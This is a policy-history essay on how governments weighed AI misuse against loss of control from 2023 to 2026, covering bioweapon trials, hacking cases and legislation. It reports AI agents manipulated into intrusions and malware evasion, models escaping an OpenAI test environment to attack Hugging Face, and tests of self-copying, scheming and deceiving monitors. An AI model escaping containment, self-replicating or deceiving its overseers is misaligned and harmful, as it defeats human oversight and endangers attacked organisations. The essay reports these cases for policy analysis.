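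The novices finished in August 2025, the paper appeared the following February, and the explanation for its main finding came nine months later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether evidence that might change their minds about a proposal will arrive in time, and so far the evidence from laboratory trials has not.

### Who has actually tried

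Trials show what volunteers can do, but not who wants to do harm. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked biological work with Claude. Gounder (2026), a physician and journalist, summarised them in *Anthropic report*. None involved a lone amateur. One scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude spent weeks trying to make bird flu spread more easily between people. A group linked to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work that could make another virus more harmful. When Claude refused, the group took its request to a different model with weaker safeguards.

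Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, warned Gounder against treating these cases as proof of a weapons programme. All the viruses were existing threats to public health, armies study diseases to protect their own troops, and a scientist might evade Anthropic's restrictions just to use the best tool available. In a separate 30-day sweep, Anthropic found about 35 biological research efforts connected with institutions in hostile states, and judged most of them ordinary civilian science.

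These cases fit OpenAI's early hint that experts gain most from a model, as do Anthropic's later tests. In a 33-person test for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctoral-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, and this time the difference was significant. The judges did not consider even the best plans fully workable. So far there is better evidence that models help people who already have most of the skills than that they widen the range of people able to attack, which was the danger Amodei described to the Senate.

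### Hacking

The evidence of misuse is much stronger for hacking, because attacks happen every day and leave records. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool, into trying to break into about thirty organisations, and they got into a few. They used the AI both to advise on the intrusions and to carry them out.

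Within a year this way of working had spread to other kinds of attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian-speaking operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It had AI agents test its malicious software against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. Criminals suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An activist with stolen access to a model ran a campaign against several victims that Anthropic judged would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

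That last comparison has no control group. Anthropic estimated how much faster, wider and deeper the attacks went than they would have without AI, and nobody can rerun the attacks to check. The company also chose its most notable cases and sees only its own customers. But it was publishing embarrassing facts about its own product, and the break-ins happened however Anthropic interpreted them. The same publication also covers conventional weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen in which people sought help with software for arms such as missiles, drones and bombs.

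In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software first. Calling a product too powerful to sell also advertises it, so an outside check was useful. That June, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, which means turning them into working attacks, and was about seven months ahead of the trend. The model's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

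Given the seven-month lead, other models could be expected to reach the same level by about the end of 2026. Restricting the model therefore gave defenders some time but did not remove the danger. Anthropic found almost no misuse of Mythos or of Claude Fable, a model of the same class that it released in June with extra safeguards. The single exception was someone illicitly using a model's answers to train another model. But few people had access to Mythos, and Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended.

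### Amodei's two to three years

In July 2023, Amodei forecast that between July 2025 and July 2026, without safeguards, models might fill in all the missing pieces of a biological attack.

He was right about the general trend, since by 2025 the leading models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting.

The laboratory trial began almost exactly two years after he spoke, and its organisers had removed the models' safeguards, so it was a fair test of the early end of his range. The models of that summer could not fill in all the pieces for a novice. They gave wrong advice about a step that required only reading and reasoning. Their help was still patchy, as his own study had found it to be in 2023.

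The evidence from 2026 is harder to judge. Models released that year no longer make some of those errors, and Anthropic's own experts did significantly better with a model than without. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. It seems reasonable to conclude that by July 2026 fewer pieces were missing and models could supply most of the written knowledge, but no one had shown that this was enough.

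No one has reported a large biological attack carried out with the help of AI, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, because such attacks were extremely rare before chatbots existed. The leading developers also put safeguards in place, so the condition in his written testimony was not met, at least for their models. Open-weight models are a partial exception, though they have usually been less capable.

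The wording also meant that the forecast could hardly turn out false. The "substantial risk" depended on nobody taking precautions, and senators could not tell whether he meant one chance in ten or one in two. His spoken warning left out that condition, which made it stronger and easier to test. According to the Center for AI Policy's record, he told the subcommittee that filling in the missing pieces would enable "many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Three years later, that had not visibly happened.

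Amodei had also named cybersecurity, nuclear technology and chemistry as areas where people might misuse AI on a grand scale, though he said biology concerned him most. Within the two to three years he had spoken of, a state had used AI to run computer break-ins and criminals had begun to do the same. Hacking, which he mentioned only briefly, became the best-documented form of serious misuse. The evidence on biology, to which he gave most of his time, still consisted of tests and a handful of blocked requests.

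## Did loss of control drop out of official documents and agencies, 2023 to 2025?

If warnings about terrorists and rival states crowded out concern about loss of control, officials who had heard those warnings should have written rules and set up offices that dealt only with terrorists and rival states. Governments published enough between 2023 and 2025 to check this. Officials could have dropped loss of control by leaving it out of a document, or by naming it without giving anyone the money or the job of dealing with it. They could also have continued the work under a security label, which can look from outside as though they had dropped it.

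The main documents differ in legal force. The UK government's introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), set the agenda for the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union then endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Neither text was legally binding. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which gave orders to federal agencies and, through them, to AI companies.

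In April 2024 Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). That October Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. In December the senators' framework led to a Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which never became law. In July 2025 the Trump administration set out its own policy in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), and the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. In September California enacted the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53.

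| Document | Misuse | Foreign adversaries | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, summit introduction, 2023 | Yes, one of two categories of risk | No, it mentions "non-state actors" | Yes, the other category |
| UK government, Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No, and China signed it | Yes, as "unintended issues of control" |
| White House, Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Yes: weapons and hacking | Yes, including foreign customers of American cloud companies | Yes, in the definition of a dangerous model |
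| *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, April 2024 | Yes: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | Yes, through checks on foreign buyers of computing power | No |
| White House, national security memorandum, October 2024 | Yes | Yes, as thieves of American technology | Yes, as "system autonomy" |
| U.S. Senate bill, December 2024 | Yes, with radiological threats added | Yes | No, apart from studies of "unforeseen" risks |
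| White House, AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, prominently | Not as a risk to test for, though it proposes research on controlling AI |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Yes | Not a listed risk | Yes, one of four risks that developers must always assess |
| California Legislature, SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | Not a listed risk | Yes, as a model evading its developer or user |

### Both dangers in 2023

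The British government devoted half of the summit's agenda to loss of control, seven months after reporters in the White House press room laughed at the idea. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies.

On the first day of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, one roundtable discussed misuse and another discussed loss of control. The UK government published the chairs' summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) as the summit's host, not as its own policy. The group on loss of control thought current systems were fairly easy to control, because they needed prompting and usually failed at long plans. But it saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from later systems, and suggested that greater restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable. The group on misuse called for urgent action but did not mention a pause.

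A week earlier, the UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* had explained loss of control at some length. It described two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it was cheaper or worked better, until they found it hard to take those decisions back. Or AI systems might act to increase their own influence.

Officials were careful not to overstate the risk, calling catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and offering modest evidence of early abilities. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated model, and they agreed with its opinion considerably more often afterwards. No system could yet survive and copy itself across the internet, though AI agents could do some of the relevant tasks.

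In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that substantial risks could come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where misuse is much easier to picture than loss of control. Because both the United States and China were to sign the declaration, it could hardly treat either country as the threat.

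Biden's order put loss of control into American policy through its definition of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such threats were making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Until officials set other technical conditions, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological. Their reports had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could copy itself, a kind of test Altman had suggested to senators that May.

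The order's instructions to agencies were narrower. Biden told the Commerce Department to develop ways to test for harmful abilities, with a focus on areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and told the Energy Department to build tools for detecting nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. He gave no agency a similar instruction to develop tests for models that evade control. Even in the year when governments took loss of control most seriously, the American government had companies report on it while federal agencies worked mainly on weapons and hacking.

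The order also relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed for national defence, so it was a security measure from the start. CNAS (2023) treated all three examples, including evasion of control, as potential national-security risks, so a national-security framing could include loss of control.

### What the senators left out

The four senators described their framework as the first in Congress to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. They meant biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney spoke of enormous risks to "our humanity at large", but he said the aim was to stop foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing AI. Under the framework, a developer would need a licence to release a frontier model, and the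 evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against the four threats.

The drafters took their computing threshold from Biden's order and cited the order as the source. The order also lists evasion of human control alongside weapons and hacking, but the drafters did not adopt that part.

On 17 May 2024, the last day for comments, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) wrote to Romney's office. It described the framework as "an excellent first step" and asked the senators to widen its scope by requiring tests for what it called model autonomy, the risk that a model behaves harmfully even when its user means well and knows what they are doing. MIRI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to check for this.

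MIRI wanted developers to run these tests during training as well as before release, because a model could do harm while its own company was testing or using it. It also wanted security rules that would stop a model from copying itself somewhere less secure. MIRI expected measures against theft to help with this at first, which supports part of Amodei's practice argument. But it thought stricter protection would take so long to build that companies should start early.

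The bill appeared seven months later with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. It added radiological threats to the list but not autonomy. The required testing practices "shall only address" ways to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill defined deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so the compulsory evaluation before deployment would not have covered a model that a company used only internally, one of the situations that worried MIRI.

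An official worried about loss of control could have raised it under only one of the bill's provisions, which would have required the new office to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" at least every two years, starting within three years, and report to Congress. But the bill also required the office's head to have national-security experience and its staff to have expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, which suggests that the sponsors expected the office to find mainly national-security risks.

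Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment" (MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). The limits on testing do not support describing it as a safeguard against misalignment.

The omission looks deliberate, since the drafters had seen a text that included loss of control and a letter asking for its inclusion. Their reasons are less clear. The bill's findings cite a September 2023 hearing on advanced technology and threats to national security, where Jeff Alstott of RAND testified. Hassan chaired the subcommittee that held it, and Romney was its senior Republican. This is the clearest documented link between a security hearing and a bill that covers only security threats.

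In July 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley led a hearing at which Amodei warned of biological attacks and Bengio and Russell explained how people might lose control of AI. In 2025 the two senators introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, list it among several measures that would oblige developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. Blumenthal and Hawley took up this risk even though they had also heard about bioweapons, perhaps because the same hearing had included a full explanation of it. But senators choose their witnesses, and Blumenthal was already asking about the threat to humanity in May 2023, so his interest may have preceded the hearing.

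### What changed with the president

Biden's October 2024 memorandum went further than the senators. The White House instructed the American AI Safety Institute, founded a year earlier within the Commerce Department, to lead voluntary tests of frontier models before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, the institute was to test at least two models, checking among other things whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models able to do so. That last ability is close to the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues would later consider most serious, AI systems building their own successors.

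Misuse still received more detailed attention. The memorandum assigned classified tests on hacking to the National Security Agency and tests on nuclear risks to the Energy Department, and ordered a plan for classified tests on chemical and biological threats. It did not assign anyone classified work on autonomy. Its list of subjects for the institute's guidance to developers included weapons, hacking, harassment and impersonation, but not autonomy. The 180 days ended in April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

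President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That ended the basis for requiring companies to report tests for both bioweapons and self-copying. Because both requirements lost their basis at the same time, the revocation doesn't fit the idea that misuse pushed loss of control aside.

When the administration published its AI Action Plan six months later, misuse returned more fully than loss of control did. The White House wanted the government's testers to evaluate frontier models for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also wanted them to check foreign systems for "backdoors" and other malicious behaviour. It reasoned that adversaries would probably soon have the dangerous abilities found in American models. These testing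 priorities did not include models acting against their own developer's wishes.

Another part of the plan did address the underlying problem, acknowledging that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes their behaviour hard to predict. It proposed a programme, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control systems and resistance to attack. The administration wanted this work because unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. CNAS would make much the same case to defence officials in 2026. Researchers could do valuable work on misalignment within this programme.

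The plan's measures against misuse carried firmer obligations than its measures on interpretability and control. It would require every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it called for enforcement instead of voluntary promises. On interpretability and control, it called for agencies to launch a programme and prioritise the subject in a forthcoming research plan, but it did not specify an amount of funding.

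### Europe, California and a narrower meaning

Meanwhile the EU and California were writing loss of control into rules for companies. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre Matheny founded, the EU code requires developers of the most capable models always to assess the risks of CBRN threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must repeat the assessment and add protections until they judge each risk acceptable. The first commitment in the text reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website is to create, implement and update a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act by other means.

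California's SB 53 concerns catastrophes in which a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An analysis for the California Assembly lists three ways a frontier model could bring one about. It could give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. It could evade the control of its developer or user. Or it could, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third applies whether a criminal started the model or the model was pursuing its own aims, so it avoids the distinction that Richard Ngo wanted the field to abandon.

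Companies must also report certain incidents to the state's emergency services office. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these include a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death. Officials could therefore learn of a misbehaving model before a catastrophe occurs.

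The meaning of loss of control had narrowed, however. In 2023 the British government had also worried that people might willingly hand decisions over to AI until they could not take them back. Biden's order and SB 53 both describe a model that evades control, so a company that willingly lets AI run everything has nothing to report under either clause. The EU code comes a little closer to the British concern because it covers whether people can still direct, change or shut down a model. Loss of control entered American law mostly in a form that resembles a security breach, in which a model hides or escapes. Officials can recognise and investigate an event like that, but a gradual handover of decisions has no clear moment that would prompt a report.

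Naming a danger in law also does little to prepare a government for it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* concluded that the risks "remain unaddressed". Governments and companies had no common framework for responding, and experts did not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to look for. An emergency office might therefore not know what to do if a developer reported an incident.

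### Britain's institute after its new name

During the summit, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented the government's new institute in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It planned for the institute to test advanced models for abilities that malicious people could use, effects on society, the security of the systems, and loss of control.

When it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government emphasised weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. The objection from the Center for AI Policy was reasonable on this evidence, since all of those harms have a perpetrator. But the subjects that the government explicitly ruled out were bias and freedom of speech. The Center itself suggested a reason for the new name that had little to do with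 runaway machines. Some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a highly partisan issue, while American politicians increasingly saw technology as a form of national power. (Chinese, it pointed out, has a single word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security.)

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, explained the change at the Munich Security Conference, and in the same speech he warned of people losing control of AI. The institute's later work is better evidence than the speech, because a minister can mention a danger without committing to act on it.

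In March 2025 the institute opened a £5 million fund for outside research on subjects including alignment and control, meaning methods for keeping an AI system safe even if it has the wrong aims. In April it published RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks self-copying into steps: getting computing power, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them elsewhere and continuing to run. None of the models tested could complete every step, but the best completed many. In July the institute announced the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million with contributions from other governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. In December it reported that the best models' success rate on its self-copying tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025.

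The institute continued to work on loss of control under its new name, and spent new money on it. The Center had feared that the institute would look only at how people misuse AI and ignore dangers from the systems themselves, but this did not happen during 2025. The name could still matter later, because officials who want to cut the alignment work could argue that it does not belong in a security body. The institute would then have to argue that a misaligned model is a security threat.

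### America's institute after its new name

Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024, much less than the £100 million Britain had begun with. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with two American companies on safety research and testing, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a law firm's summary. Later that year it worked with the British institute to test a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The two institutes reported on the models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, the last of which has some bearing on loss of control.

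In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a break with regulation and censorship carried out in the name of national security. He told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. He did not list autonomy, which Biden's memorandum had named eight months earlier. The focus on "demonstrable" risks also made autonomy harder to include, since in mid-2025 most evidence for loss of control came from staged experiments.

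CAISI's best-known tests that year followed this remit. In September 2025 it compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones on performance, cost, security and repetition of the Chinese government's claims. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had slipped into their work. These agents act against their users' wishes only because someone has hijacked them, so a test for misalignment would have to leave out the attacker and observe what the agent did by itself.

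Outside experts asked the government to do more. In November 2025, CNAS (2025) recommended making CAISI the government's lead body on AI risks and funding it "sufficiently". It also wanted officials to plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation proved inadequate. CSIS later asked CAISI to develop standard templates for classifying and reporting misaligned behaviour, arguing that without clearer categories, policymakers might overreact or do nothing.

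The American record for 2025 is therefore mixed. The Action Plan includes research on controlling AI but no funding for it, and CAISI's remit includes nothing on loss of control. Of the two countries, only Britain clearly continued the work at full strength.

### What would show that the misuse message was to blame

The Romney bill is the one strong case for critics who say that attention to misuse drove out attention to loss of control, but the overall pattern mostly counts against them. Biden's order, his memorandum, the EU code and SB 53 all cover weapons and hacking in detail, and all include loss of control too. Every text in the table that includes loss of control also includes misuse. The texts that omit loss of control came from one group of senators and one administration.

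The best evidence about the senators would be earlier drafts of the framework and the bill. If one draft included evasion of control and a later one did not, a staff memo or email might explain the deletion. The other public comments would also help, since they would show whether MIRI was almost alone in asking for autonomy tests. Romney left the Senate in January 2025, and his former staff may now be free to describe their reasons.

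Those reasons would lead to different conclusions. The staff may never have heard a serious case for loss of control because the experts who briefed them talked only about weapons. That would be displacement, and it would support the advocates of directness. They may have heard the case and found it unconvincing, or judged that nobody yet knew how to test for loss of control. MIRI itself admitted that such tests were much harder to design than tests for misuse. The staff may also have believed in the danger and left it out to keep the bill bipartisan and acceptable to industry. The misuse message would then have reflected Senate politics more than it shaped them.

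It would be harder to prove that the focus on misuse gave the Trump administration political cover for neglecting loss of control, because the administration distrusted talk of AI safety in general. Researchers would need an example of an official turning down work on loss of control on the grounds that CAISI's weapons tests already dealt with AI risk. Such an example would show that the cause was more specific than a general dislike of regulation.

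Staff time and budgets would be the best evidence of whether agencies shifted from autonomy tests to weapons tests. If hours spent on autonomy tests fell while hours on weapons tests rose and the total stayed the same, weapons tests displaced autonomy tests. If both fell, the cause was probably a cut to the agency. If both rose, as they seem to have done in Britain, neither displaced the other. The American government does not appear to have published such a breakdown for CAISI.

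## What brought loss of control into US politics in 2026?

At the end of 2025, loss of control was not among the dangers that the Trump administration had told CAISI, its testing body, to look for. By December 2026, members of Congress had written several bills about models escaping human control. President Trump had called AI takeover a hoax and two weeks later signed an accord in which companies promised to monitor their models' alignment.

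Three developments could explain the change. AI agents had broken into real computer systems, people working at the leading companies had warned the public, and lawmakers had spent three years hearing about weapons and foreign rivals. Those three years may have prepared lawmakers to take a less familiar danger seriously, as Amodei's practice argument predicts. The dates help separate these explanations, because an incident in July 2026 cannot have caused a bill that senators wrote in 2025.

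### Before the incidents

The House China committee's hearing in June 2025, where Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from "The Matrix", was an early sign that a security committee could take up loss of control. One witness was Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which campaigns for safeguards on powerful AI. A year later he endorsed a bill that would require AI companies to maintain an off switch, and he still argued in terms of competition. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office. He expected developers who could shut down their agents to win customers from those who could not.

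Senators Hawley and Blumenthal went further that year with S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI and give Congress evidence on which to base later rules. Its opening clause put risks to national security first, ahead of those to public safety, civil liberties and jobs. But it also described AI as advancing towards human-level ability "in virtually all domains", as people who fear loss of control usually do.

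The programme would have ended with a plan for permanent oversight. Under the U.S. Senate text, the plan would have had to analyse what the tests showed about "weaponization potential, self-replication capabilities, scheming behaviors", autonomous decisions and automated AI development. Scheming means that a model hides its aims from its overseers. Of these subjects, only weaponization potential is mainly about misuse.

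Hawley and Blumenthal had therefore put loss of control into a bill before any of the 2026 incidents. They had heard about both dangers at their July 2023 hearing, so their bill fits the case for directness at least as well as the practice argument.

### Mythos and the start of release approval

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. This warning about misuse had an effect in Congress. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a national AI law that overrode state laws. He finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had moved her to support the bill.

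The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page House draft published on 4 June, would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would also have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and required large developers to plan for risks and report serious incidents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its limits on states.

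Trahan is the clearest example of a lawmaker who came to address loss of control through concern about misuse. Her fear of hackers led her to support a draft that also dealt with models escaping control. But Obernolte had already been working on the draft for months when she joined him, so her worry about hacking explains her support better than it explains the draft's contents.

President Trump also reacted, signing an order on AI safety and cybersecurity days before the draft appeared. The order relied on voluntary reviews of new models. In June the Commerce Department went further and placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and have it find and exploit software flaws (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan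 bill* (2026)).

The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, but it had shown that it could take a model off the market using a law meant to keep American technology from foreigners. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) had written in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that a proposal to require approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's existing approach.

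Release approval thus grew out of fear of misuse. It could also delay a model that tests showed to be misaligned, the kind of carry-over Amodei had predicted. But it does not cover models still inside the company, and the next alarm came from one of those.

### The July incident

In mid-July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The agent combined an OpenAI GPT model with an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had been testing internally how well its models could hack, and had prompted them to attempt complicated attacks. The models broke out of the test environment.

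OpenAI was measuring the models' potential for misuse when it lost control of them. One could say that the models did what the prompt asked but in the wrong place, and that this was more a failure of containment than a case of models pursuing their own aims. Richard Ngo had argued that the distinction between misuse and misalignment would stop being useful once AI systems worked as agents, and the incident is a good example of this.

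Members of Congress acted without first settling what kind of failure it was. On 23 July Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill requiring a "kill switch" for the most powerful models. Lieu said AI systems can "go rogue" and "even resist human intervention". Moran said people should keep the ability to control the technology they build.

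Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or restrict a model in an emergency. An article republished by Rep. Lieu's office lists possible triggers, including an AI that conceals its abilities or evades orders to shut down, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The homeland security secretary would first consult the Director of National Intelligence and the commerce secretary. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

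Lieu and Moran had put a security department in charge of loss of control, which no office had been responsible for in 2023. A company can use the off switch to shut down copies of a model on its own computers, but not a copy running on machines it cannot reach.

### What the FRONTIER Act says about losing control

Obernolte and Trahan had meanwhile turned their work into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose printed text is dated 22 July. The act's definition of catastrophic risk has the same threshold as California's SB 53 and nearly the same three causes, including a model "evading control" of its developer or user.

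Judging by the resemblance, loss of control probably reached the House text through California's law. California enacted that law in September 2025, well before Mythos or the Hugging Face attack, so the House drafters had wording ready to adapt. Mythos brought the effort a Democratic partner, and the July incident made it more urgent.

The bill's list of "critical safety incidents" is stricter. A developer would have to deal with any loss of control, and with any model that deceives it to defeat its monitoring in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The drafters exempted deception in a test designed to provoke it, but made no such exception for loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the loss-of-control clause requires no deaths, damage or proof of catastrophic risk. Its writer, who is not a lawyer, thought the clause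 would cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI's July incident would have counted.

Two other provisions matter for loss of control. First, a company's safety plan must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it. The bill that grew out of Senator Romney's framework left internal use out of its compulsory evaluation. Second, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers.

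The text does not define loss of control, so companies and officials would have to argue about what counts. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, some dangerous models could fall below it. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities, including some of the military uses that worried CNAS.

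As late as 2024, Obernolte was contrasting the "Terminator" films with the serious risks of AI. In July 2026 he introduced this bill, whose drafters expected a developer to report that its own model had deceived it. He could still call the robots in films a distraction, because the bill describes the danger as a safety incident and does not mention machines that want power.

### Warnings from inside the companies

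In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the speed of automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office described the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and build their successors by themselves.

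In the second week of September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

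Lawmakers responded with several new bipartisan efforts in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out, according to Solender's Axios article *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Two House members were founding a caucus that would start work on a federal framework. Lieu was promoting his kill-switch bill again and had privately suggested a bipartisan committee on AI if Democrats won the House.

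On 13 September Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" because many AI companies and their workers are in his state. He said that harbingers of the threat had appeared more recently, as developers lost control of "rogue collusive AI agents", and he described this loss of control as "science fiction come to life".

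His account suggests that he learned from the warnings what to look for and then recognized it in the incidents. In 2023, Amodei and Bengio both admitted to senators that loss of control might sound like science fiction, and they had to persuade the senators to keep listening. By 2026, a senator could cite loss of control as a reason to act.

### The senators' letter and the president's hoax

That same week, Hawley and Blumenthal were asking congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. In a letter that Solender obtained, they wrote that "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts that the agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". Their bill names scheming, self-replication and automated AI development, but in the letter they focused on damage to computer networks, a danger that any colleague on a security committee would recognise.

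This was sensible advocacy, because senators who had never heard of misalignment could still vote for the bill. But the choice also shows that the security framing persisted even after real loss-of-control incidents had occurred. The senators said little about why the agents had gone rogue, and a colleague could read their letter as a case for better network defence.

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a blunter letter to Senate leaders from a coalition of 20 organisations. ARI (2026) and its allies wrote that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and complained that companies had not been open about losing control of unreleased models. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies.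 In 2023, critics had objected that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms to consumers and workers, but by 2026 groups that campaign on such harms had signed the warning.

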